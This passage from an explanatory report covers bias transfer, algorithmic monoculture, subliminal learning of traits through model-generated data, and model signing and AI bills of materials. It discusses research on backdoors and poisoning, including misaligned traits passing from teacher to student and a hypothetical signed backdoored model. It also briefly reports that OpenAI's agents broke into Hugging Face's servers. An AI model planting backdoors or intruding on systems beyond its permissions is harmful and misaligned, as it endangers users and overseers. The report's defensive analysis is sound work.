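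| Gab, after earlier training on Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after earlier training on Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction carried over well when both stages used data from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the earlier training itself. In the change from Stormfront to Gab, for example, that training reduced the score from 20.0 to 14.0. The correction reduced it only to 12.2, a further drop smaller than the variation between runs. A correction by the developer worked much better in every row.

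In another test, adding an earlier training stage increased bias, even with the correction. Jin and colleagues trained a model to predict occupations and then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without the occupation training, 10.5 with ordinary occupation training and 9.3 with the corrected version. Correcting three biases at once was unreliable, and one version produced a usable pronoun model in only one of six runs.

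Steed and colleagues regard Jin and colleagues' results as broadly consistent with their own. Jin and colleagues got better results, possibly because they trained the model to stop relying on group names in a similar task, whereas Steed and colleagues removed an association from the model's word representations before fine-tuning, which could then restore it.

Many developers can't easily make the correction themselves. They may not know which customers belong to which group, and collecting that information raises privacy problems. For these developers, a corrected base model is better than nothing, but Jin and colleagues warn that it comes with no guarantee and that they may still have to test their products for bias. They may also be legally required to do so.

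### When every firm rejects the same person

A bias or error that reaches many products can do more harm than the same error in one. Suppose three firms each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject the same person 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, they all reject the same 10%. Among 10,000 qualified applicants, 1,000 would then get no offer, instead of 10. Each firm's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no firm could discover the problem by auditing its own decisions.

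Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many organisations make decisions with the same model or with models that share important parts. *Picking on the Same Person* measures its effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

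$H$ is 1 when mistakes are independent. In the example with one shared model, it is 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100. The paper found that sharing training data reliably increased $H$. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. These mixed results fit the evidence on bias transfer, since fine-tuning changes some of a base model's errors but not others.

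Firms that choose different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

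In 2026, critics objected that such estimates depend on the baseline, which is how often unrelated models would be expected to agree. If two models choose at random among three wrong options, they agree a third of the time, so 60% looks high. But if one tempting option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong would agree 53.5% of the time, which makes 60% much less remarkable.

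The same problem affects $H$. Suppose half of the qualified applicants have clear CVs, which each firm wrongly rejects 2% of the time, and half have confusing ones, which each firm wrongly rejects 18% of the time. Each firm's overall error rate is still 10%. Even if the firms share nothing and decide independently, all three will wrongly reject about 0.29% of qualified applicants, nearly three times the simple estimate of 0.1%. An analyst who ignored the difference between the CVs would blame monoculture for the excess. The analyst could also miss a real monoculture by treating every shared mistake as a sign of a difficult case, because a model's flaws can make a case difficult.

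The choice of baseline doesn't change the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects, but it does matter when deciding what to do about it. If a shared model is the cause, one firm could help by switching to a model with different errors, although finding one may be hard if the most accurate models tend to fail on the same people. If the CVs would confuse any reader, a new model would change little, and the firms would do better to ask those applicants for more information.

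## Can traits pass from one model to another through generated data?

A trait can pass from one model to another through data the first model generated, even when the trait is never mentioned in the data. Researchers have produced this effect repeatedly since 2025, mostly with harmless traits such as a fondness for owls. The effect is usually strongest when both models start from the same weights.

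Much of what a student model inherits through distillation is easy to explain. If the claims assistant wrongly rejects claims from one district, the phone version trained on its answers learns to do the same. The company could find and remove the bad answers, but only if a person or a filter can recognise the trait in the data.

### The number experiments

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that traits survived this kind of filtering and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard every reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt,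 and ask it in 50 different ways what its favourite animal is.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model. In the best-known test, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students of a teacher that favoured owls named owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or solutions to simple maths problems. Nature Asia's Japanese summary reports that students of a misaligned teacher, one whose training had made it behave harmfully, also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

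Cloud and colleagues also trained students built on a different base model from the teacher's, and these generally didn't pick up the trait. If the lists had contained a message that any model could read, such as numbers people associate with cats, changing the base model should have mattered much less. In another control, they shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies, which sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. This suggests that the order of the numbers mattered as well as which numbers were chosen.

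The effect was inconsistent even when the teacher and student shared a base model. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successes for 7 of 18 animals in the original results. It proposes that a model's weights link some animals to unrelated numbers, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. When the researchers told a Qwen model that it loved a particular number, the model became more likely to name the linked animal for 12 of the 18 animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer stronger, which supports the idea of accidental links.

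### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about models with the same starting weights, and its core takes only a few lines. Write $z(\theta)$ for the list of outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on the student's training inputs. Both models start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in weights, $d$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs at $\theta_0$, a table of how fast each output changes as each weight increases. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately

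$$z(\theta_0 + d) - z(\theta_0) \approx Jd$$

The student's training reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(\theta) - z(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$. At the starting point, the gradient of this error is approximately $-J^\top J d$, so one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

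$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, $d$ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

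Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$, and the teacher's weights change by $d = (0.3, -0.1)$. Then $Jd = 0.1$, and with $\eta = 1$ the student's weights change by $(0.1, 0.2)$. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is still positive, at $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$.

The proof does not establish how large the effect is. If the teacher's change barely alters its outputs on the training inputs, $Jd$ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about the trait. Zhang and Chen (2026) show this with small image classifiers in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. They made a teacher confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. The student made the same mistake at 41% of the teacher's rate in a very narrow network, but almost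 never in two convolutional networks, a common design for images.

The proof also doesn't cover large changes or many steps. $J$ changes as the weights move, so a later step could take the student in another direction. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the start, but only up to a point, and then learned less. Real language models also train on sampled words instead of exact outputs, and usually with a more complicated rule than a plain gradient step.

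Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a full training run of one of Cloud and colleagues' simplest experiments. A teacher model learned to recognise digits. A student model started from the same random weights, saw only images of noise, and learned to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

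Learning to match the extra outputs also helped with digits on 78% of training steps, but only slightly, as the average similarity between the gradients for the two tasks was 0.0075 out of a possible 1. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The whole effect therefore came from a tiny bias repeated over many steps. Removing the shared part would be an excellent defence, but a developer would need to know which trait to remove. A milder method, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49%.

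### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is a by-product of training with LoRA adapters. They varied the adapter's rank, which is the width of its two thin grids. The claims company's adapter has a rank of 16. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers. After training on data from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

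The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50% figure comes from students given Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. When tested without that prompt, the same students mentioned wolves in 13% of answers. A developer who tests a model under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Feng (2026) replied that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although adapters of different ranks need different rates. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, low-rank adapters picked up the trait from 10,000 examples. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning needed more, up to a million examples for full fine-tuning. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples was less effective than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

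Feng's post is preliminary and mostly concerns one model, but it tests the disputed explanation directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found the effect with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA can greatly reduce the data needed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's answers towards a trait when added to the model's internal activity. The researchers found that students learn the vector behind their teacher's trait, and a single direction of this kind is simple enough for a small adapter to store. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) likewise treats the student's task as recovering a direction from very noisy evidence,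 which would explain why most demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples.

### Do the two models need the same starting point?

The proof shows that, under its assumptions, a shared starting point is enough for some transfer, but it leaves open whether transfer can happen without one. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) call a shared start a strict prerequisite in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, though their experiments cover only the digit task.

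Tang and colleagues tested language models in October 2026 and found that traits could pass between them without a shared start. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. Only the first row of the table meets the proof's condition, because models that start with the same random weights no longer match after different pre-training.

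| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pre-training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, compared with a matched student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The controls are all the students of unbiased models. In the last row, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance, more than 586 would do so only about one time in twenty. So traits do transfer between separately trained models, but the effect is typically tiny. The strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

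Tang and colleagues found larger effects across models with another method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some of them from different families. But with this method, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from those probabilities in a related test, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. A company that distils a model through an API often sees only the model's text, so the number experiments are a closer guide to the company's risk.

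Ordinary prose may transfer traits between unrelated models better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports transferring positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and other subjects through normal-looking text. But as Tang and colleagues point out, prose can carry meaning related to the trait, so it is a less strict test than a list of numbers.

### Images and related traits

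A trait learned from numbers can also affect how a model handles images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists, using a Qwen model that processes both text and pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite subject. The researchers then used some students to interpret prompts for an unmodified image generator. A student whose teacher favoured cats increased the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Students whose teachers had a preference for a colour or an art style had almost no effect on the pictures. Teacher and student always had the same base, so the study shows a trait moving from text to images only within one model family.

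A student model may also learn the subject without the teacher's attitude to it. When Amjith and colleagues told a teacher to hate cats, its students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The effect varied by trait, as students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely chose it as their favourite.

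Sometimes the student picks up a related trait instead of the teacher's. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student favour green. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers in each test, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's answer gained most in about a quarter of cases, compared with the one in thirty expected by chance. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss what the student learned.

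### A teacher missing from the family tree

These experiments show that a record of where a model's weights came from can miss a source of inherited traits. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes a Qwen model, uses it to write 100,000 practice questions and answers, and publishes them as a dataset. The hobbyist then trains the original Qwen model on that dataset. His model's list of base models correctly names Qwen and omits the stranger's model, because he never used its weights. But the two models share a base, and hidden transfer tends to be strongest when they do. A bill of materials would reveal the connection only if it recorded which model generated the data.

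The hidden risk is probably smaller for the claims company's phone model. A smaller model can't start from the assistant's weights. When Tang and colleagues trained one size of Pythia on number lists from another, the student beat every control in only 18% of runs, with a median gain of 1.9 points. Wrong answers that the student can copy directly are a more obvious danger.

It's also uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to serious flaws. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues considered the traits they studied simplistic and wanted more research on complex ones. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor passed to a student model in this way, so the effect isn't limited to favourite animals. According to *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, small changes to an experiment can remove the effect, and nobody can yet reliably predict which traits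 will pass. An attacker therefore couldn't be sure that a chosen flaw would pass to another model.

Knowing the teacher's name wouldn't be enough either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at either the beginning or the end. Both kinds of teacher showed about the same preference when tested, but those trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it. A developer would need to know how the teacher was trained as well as how it behaves.

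A developer who has the dataset can search it for hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that looks for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the data. The method named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best existing method the researchers tried. It sometimes found the animal even when a student trained on the data had not picked up the preference, so a positive result is a reason to test the student but doesn't prove that it has the trait. In these tests, the researchers used the same model to generate and search the data, so a developer who doesn't know which model wrote the dataset would first have to guess.

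## What do signatures and bills of materials prove?

A valid signature proves that a model's files have not changed since a particular person or organisation signed them. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. It proves less than a signature because most of its entries rely on what each component's supplier reported, and neither shows how a model will behave.

A signature can stop some attacks in which an outsider replaces a model file, and a bill of materials can help a company find which of its products are derived from a model with a newly discovered flaw.

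### Signing and checking a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a group of technology companies and open-source developers, has a common method for signing models of any size and format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

Suppose the laboratory wants to sign the base model behind the claims assistant. Its signing program first computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration files and the chat template. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is always 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

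The program then writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. For $k$ files with names $n_i$ and contents $f_i$, the manifest is

$$m = \{(n_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (n_k, H(f_k))\}$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The laboratory signs the manifest with its private key, a secret number that nobody else has. It publishes the manifest and the signature $s$ in a separate file, so it doesn't have to alter the model's own files.

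The claims company downloads the folder and receives files with contents $f'_i$, which may or may not match the originals. Before loading them, its program makes two checks:

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(f'_i) = H(f_i) \ \text{for every } i$$

The first check uses the laboratory's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the laboratory signed the manifest. The second recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If an attacker changes the weights, the second check fails. If the attacker also rewrites the manifest to match the changed weights, the first check fails, because the attacker can't produce the laboratory's signature for the new manifest.

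One signature covers the whole folder because a mismatch between files, such as the right weights with an altered template, can make a model go wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives two reasons for still hashing each file separately. First, a computer can hash several files at once, which saves time with large models. Hashing a 131-gigabyte model one file at a time, at one gigabyte a second, would take over two minutes. Second, a user who needs only the safetensors copy of the weights can check that copy and ignore the pickle version in the same folder.

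The Coalition, an industry group, advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Users should check the signature right after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it, in case someone has changed the downloaded file. A valid signature doesn't make a pickle file safe to load, so a company may also want to reject pickle files, even signed ones.

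### Whose signature is it?

If a signer keeps the same key for years, a thief who copies it could sign malicious models in the signer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, so a laboratory can look for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

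Anyone can sign a model, so the user has to decide whose signature to accept. With Sigstore, the OMS checking program requires the user to enter the identity they expect. The impostor who copied OpenAI's model card in May 2026 could have signed his upload with his own account, and the signature would have been valid. Verification would have failed only for users who asked for OpenAI's signature and knew which account or key belonged to OpenAI.

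A signature could also have protected people who still downloaded models from an abandoned Hugging Face username. A stranger who registers the hobbyist's old username doesn't get the hobbyist's private key, so the stranger's file would fail the signature check. If the signature were tied to the hub account instead, the check would catch the file only if the hub treated the new account as a different identity.

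### Signatures and hashes from the hub

A hub can display its own hash next to each file, and a user can check the download against it. This catches a file that was damaged or altered in transit. It doesn't help if an intruder controls the hub, because the intruder can replace both the file and the hash.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so this kind of intrusion is realistic. An intruder may not have changed any models, but users who have only the hub's hashes must rely on the hub's investigation to find out. Users who have a publisher's signature and got the publisher's key from a source other than the hub can check their copies themselves.

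The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is true only if the hub has no control over the keys and identities involved. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the same online service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, though a user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier would notice the change.

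A similar problem could arise if the hub signs models for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders don't need to manage a key or learn a new tool, but an intruder with enough control over the hub might be able to sign models under other people's names. Sigstore's public log would record the false signatures, though somebody would have to look for them.

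### Signing a modified model

The laboratory's signature covers only the laboratory's own files. When the hobbyist fine-tunes the model, the weights and their hash change, so the original signature no longer matches. Merging and compression have the same effect. The claims company downloaded a compressed copy from a repackager, so it can't use the laboratory's signature to check that file, even if everyone involved was honest.

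The Coalition proposes signature chaining, in which each person who changes a model signs the new version and passes on the earlier signed claims. For the claims assistant, the chain would need signatures from the laboratory, the hobbyist, the stranger whose model he merged with his own, and the repackager. If the repackager didn't sign, the company could still verify the older models but would have no proof that its compressed copy came from them.

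Even a complete chain of signatures doesn't prove what each signer did to the model. The repackager might sign a statement that he compressed the hobbyist's model, giving the hashes of the original and the result. The hashes identify the two files but don't show how he turned one into the other. He could have added a malicious chat template and signed the altered file. The company could catch this change by comparing the template with the one in the laboratory's signed folder, but it couldn't check the compressed weights that way.

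### Attestations about how a model was made

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as a model or a dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts the statements a signer might make about a model into three categories:

- An integrity claim identifies the model by its hash.
- A provenance claim describes the process and the inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim covers other facts, such as the model's score on a benchmark.

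The in-toto project provides a common format for attestations. Each statement lists the files it applies to and their hashes, followed by the claim. OMS uses this format for its manifest, so developers can later add other claims, such as a model card, without inventing a new kind of signature.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for provenance claims about software. A SLSA attestation identifies the service that built an application from source code and what that service produced. It can also list the instructions and source files used. At the lowest build level, this record only has to exist. The next level requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, and the third requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the developer's build steps.

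These requirements address a weakness of ordinary signatures. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company's software was being built. The company then signed the result, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. A build attestation gives investigators more to examine, and a service that keeps its signing key separate from the build makes that record harder to fake.

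For a model, training takes the place of the build. When the claims company trains its adapter, its training service could sign a statement that adapter $a$ resulted from running script $c$ on base model $b$ and dataset $d$, with a hash for each of the four. If the company later discovered that someone had poisoned dataset $d$, it could search its records for every adapter trained on that exact file. The Coalition says auditors who find a biased model could likewise trace the bias to the data or training step responsible.

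The statement is more trustworthy if a separate service makes it, because the hobbyist then can't name a different dataset from the one he used. But the service records only which file it read. If 100 of the 50,000 examples in that file teach the model a backdoor, the attestation will identify the dataset accurately without revealing those examples.

The Coalition recommends that users first decide whose statements to trust, and reduce that trust if a statement proves false. This is reasonable, but it works only if someone detects the false statement. When the Coalition wrote in September 2025, attestations of this kind were also less developed for models than for ordinary software. OpenSSF still planned to add support for signed provenance claims to its signing tools in a future release.

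### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component of a product, with its version and maker, in a form that other programs can process. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with agencies from more than a dozen other countries.

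An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds models and datasets to the list. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) reports that both formats can now record a model's provenance, lineage and licence. In March 2026, OWASP CycloneDX published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM*.

A format provides places for information but doesn't settle which places a supplier should fill. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of minimum elements for AI. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's page for the document, presents it as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an AI-BOM. Suppliers are free to ignore it. The list has seven clusters of fields:

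| Cluster | Fields | What the fields cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product, its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, maker, hash, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, contents and sensitivity |
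| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the product |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The model hash and the producer field are among the four kinds of information in the list most relevant to inherited flaws. The model hash identifies the exact file, and whoever writes the bill of materials should enter "unknown" if they don't have the file. The producer field gives the name of whoever made the model. It can list several companies if different ones did the pre-training and the fine-tuning, but the names alone may not show which company did which.

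The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts a model's lineage in its description, together with its capabilities and known limitations, rather than in a field of its own. The description should name the models used for fine-tuning or distillation, including a teacher model, even though the student contains none of its weights. A separate dataset field covers how synthetic data was produced. A careful author could use it to name the model that generated the data, which would help expose the hidden connections between models that matter for subliminal learning.

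The training field covers techniques such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and a link to a model card may be enough to fill it. Many model cards are automatically generated, so the field is easy to complete without providing much information.

None of the fields is specifically about bias. A supplier could mention bias under a model's known limitations, but the suggested dataset statistics are general ones, such as the mean and variance. An insurer that wanted to know how the assistant treats different groups of customers would have to ask separately.

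Friedman and Leiserson object that some of the fields, such as security controls, are too open-ended for different suppliers to fill in consistently. One supplier might list every filter it uses while another writes "input filtering", so a customer's software couldn't compare the two. They propose starting with a shorter list of what suppliers can provide now, including names, versions, hashes, licences and direct suppliers. They would also include a model's lineage, though they warn that it's hard to document after merging or extensive retraining.

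### A bill of materials for the claims assistant

The table shows part of what the claims company could write about its own product, and who could confirm each entry.

| Information | Entry | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | SHA-256 hash of the compressed file | The company can compute it |
| Model producers | A laboratory, two hobbyists and a repackager | Account names on the hub, unless each of them signed |
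| Lineage | Laboratory's model, fine-tuned for insurance, merged with a summarising model, then compressed | The hobbyist's and repackager's word |
| Training of the base model | Pre-training on undisclosed text, then instruction and safety training | The laboratory's word |
| Insurance dataset | 50,000 questions and answers, original source unknown | The hobbyist's word |
| Data behind the summarising model | Unknown | Nothing |
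| Adapter | Hash of the adapter, trained on the company's past claims | The company's own records |
| Security test results | Refusal rate of the laboratory's model | The laboratory's word, for an earlier version of the model |

The company can confirm what it did itself and which file it has. Almost everything it knows about the model's earlier history comes from other people. Without a signature, the hash shows only which file the company downloaded, not who made it. The insurer that buys the assistant can confirm even less, because it also has to take the company's word for the adapter.

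Some of the gaps are hard to close. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial models come from suppliers who treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Suppliers may also not know some information themselves, such as a dataset's original source or how earlier owners filtered it. Friedman and Leiserson argue for keeping these fields and marking the gaps, partly because a visible gap might pressure suppliers to disclose more.

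CISA wants authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The laboratory would have to write that it was withholding the source of its pre-training text. The claims company would truthfully write "unknown" for the same text. A customer who sees only the company's version wouldn't learn that the laboratory knows the source.

A signature on the bill of materials shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. CISA points out that confirming its accuracy and completeness is a separate problem. For ordinary software, a customer can use a tool that examines the finished program for components missing from the list. Such tools look for code, so they wouldn't reveal the hobbyist's undeclared dataset.

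Microsoft's Courtenay Ngo, writing for the industry group SAFECode, says an AI-BOM is valuable because it provides visibility and the means to verify components. The claims assistant's list is better for visibility than for verification. It gives the company hashes to check and names to contact, but it doesn't verify the hobbyist's account of how he trained his model.

### Tracing a newly discovered flaw

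A bill of materials is most useful after someone finds a problem. Suppose researchers report a backdoor in the summarising model that the hobbyist merged into his own. If he listed that model as a source and the company copied the name into its records, a search would find the connection within minutes. Without the record, the company might never learn that the report applied to its product.

Searching by hash alone would find only exact copies. The summarising model, the merged model and the compressed copy are each derived from the one before, but all have different hashes, so finding descendants depends on the lineage entries. People also reuse and abbreviate names, so Friedman and Leiserson advise against using a name as the only way to identify a model.

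A match also means something different for a model than for a software library. CISA expects an SBOM to be complete enough that customers can rule out a vulnerability if the faulty component isn't listed. If it is listed, the supplier can issue a security notice stating whether the product is vulnerable. An engineer can often settle this by checking whether the product uses the faulty code. To check for an inherited backdoor, a company would have to test its own version of the model, because in experiments further training sometimes removed a backdoor and sometimes left it fully working. The company can use lineage records to decide which products to test first, but not to predict the results.

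### How widely developers use these tools

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, though it doesn't say how many that is. It calls itself the first major hub to offer signed models. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. A user can confirm with NVIDIA's certificate that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the files match the ones Meta released. The user would also need a signature from Meta to check that.

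The Kaggle experiment showed that a hub can sign and check models without changing how people upload them. OpenSSF describes the system as a prototype and does not say how many models were signed. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025) that open hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training.

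These announcements show that signing works at the scale of a commercial catalogue, but not what share of public models are signed. NVIDIA could introduce signing with one decision because it controls its own publishing process, whereas Hugging Face has millions of models from people who may not know that signing exists. NVIDIA encourages all publishers to adopt OMS, and if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it can decide whether to ask uploaders for signatures.

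Signatures also have no effect unless users check them. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of such checks in the common ways that public code loads flagged models. A hub could check signatures automatically and display the result, as Kaggle did, but users would again be relying on the hub. A check built into the program that loads the model would protect users better, and developers wouldn't each have to remember to run it.

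Bills of materials for AI are at an earlier stage. Friedman and Leiserson call their practical use "nascent". They know of several companies that sell tools for making them, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally. By comparison, more than 24 tools for ordinary SBOMs were registered for a CISA showcase in 2024. These figures don't measure how many finished products come with a bill of materials.

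Automatic tools can't fill in information that nobody wrote down. Most models on Hugging Face come without information about bias, so many AI-BOMs would probably have large gaps even if everyone adopted the format. A tool could still collect file names, hashes and licences, so a bill of materials could look fairly complete while lacking the information most relevant to inherited flaws.

### A correctly signed backdoor

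Suppose the hobbyist plants a backdoor in his insurance model by adding 100 poisoned examples to his dataset. He trains the model and signs it with his own key. His bill of materials accurately lists the base model, the training method and the dataset, with a correct hash for each file. The company's checks all succeed because the files match their hashes and the model, including its backdoor, hasn't changed since he signed it.

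A signed test result wouldn't necessarily help either. The hobbyist could have an independent tester certify that the model gets 88% of practice claims right. That figure could be accurate and the test could still miss the backdoor, because none of the practice claims contains the trigger.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it goes too far in saying that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability if a model fails. A signature may help a producer show that somebody else altered the model after signing. If the flaw was already there, the signature is evidence that the producer released the flawed model.

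That accountability helps somewhat against attackers. Once someone discovers the backdoor, companies can reject everything else the hobbyist signed and search for products built on his models. Accountability may not deter a stranger who can open a new account the next day, but a laboratory with a reputation and customers has more to lose. Deterrence doesn't apply to unintended flaws, since no attacker planted them.

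Friedman and Leiserson make the same point about AI-BOMs, which can show what a system is built from but can't fully describe its behaviour at a given moment. The problem is greater for agents, whose tools and information sources may change while they work. If the claims assistant gains access to a new payment system, a backdoor could do more damage, but the model's hash stays the same.

But hashes and signatures can make tests of behaviour more reliable. If an auditor signs a report containing the model's hash, the insurer can check months later that it's still running the weights the auditor tested.

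## Can a model's ancestry and training be checked independently?

Outsiders can often check a model's ancestry, especially if they can download its weights, because a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Checking how someone trained a model is much harder. The available methods either work only for small models, need too much computing power or depend on hardware that an attacker can tamper with.

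Independent checks matter because the lineage listed in a bill of materials is usually only its author's claim, and some developers omit the base model.

### How Composer 2's base model became public

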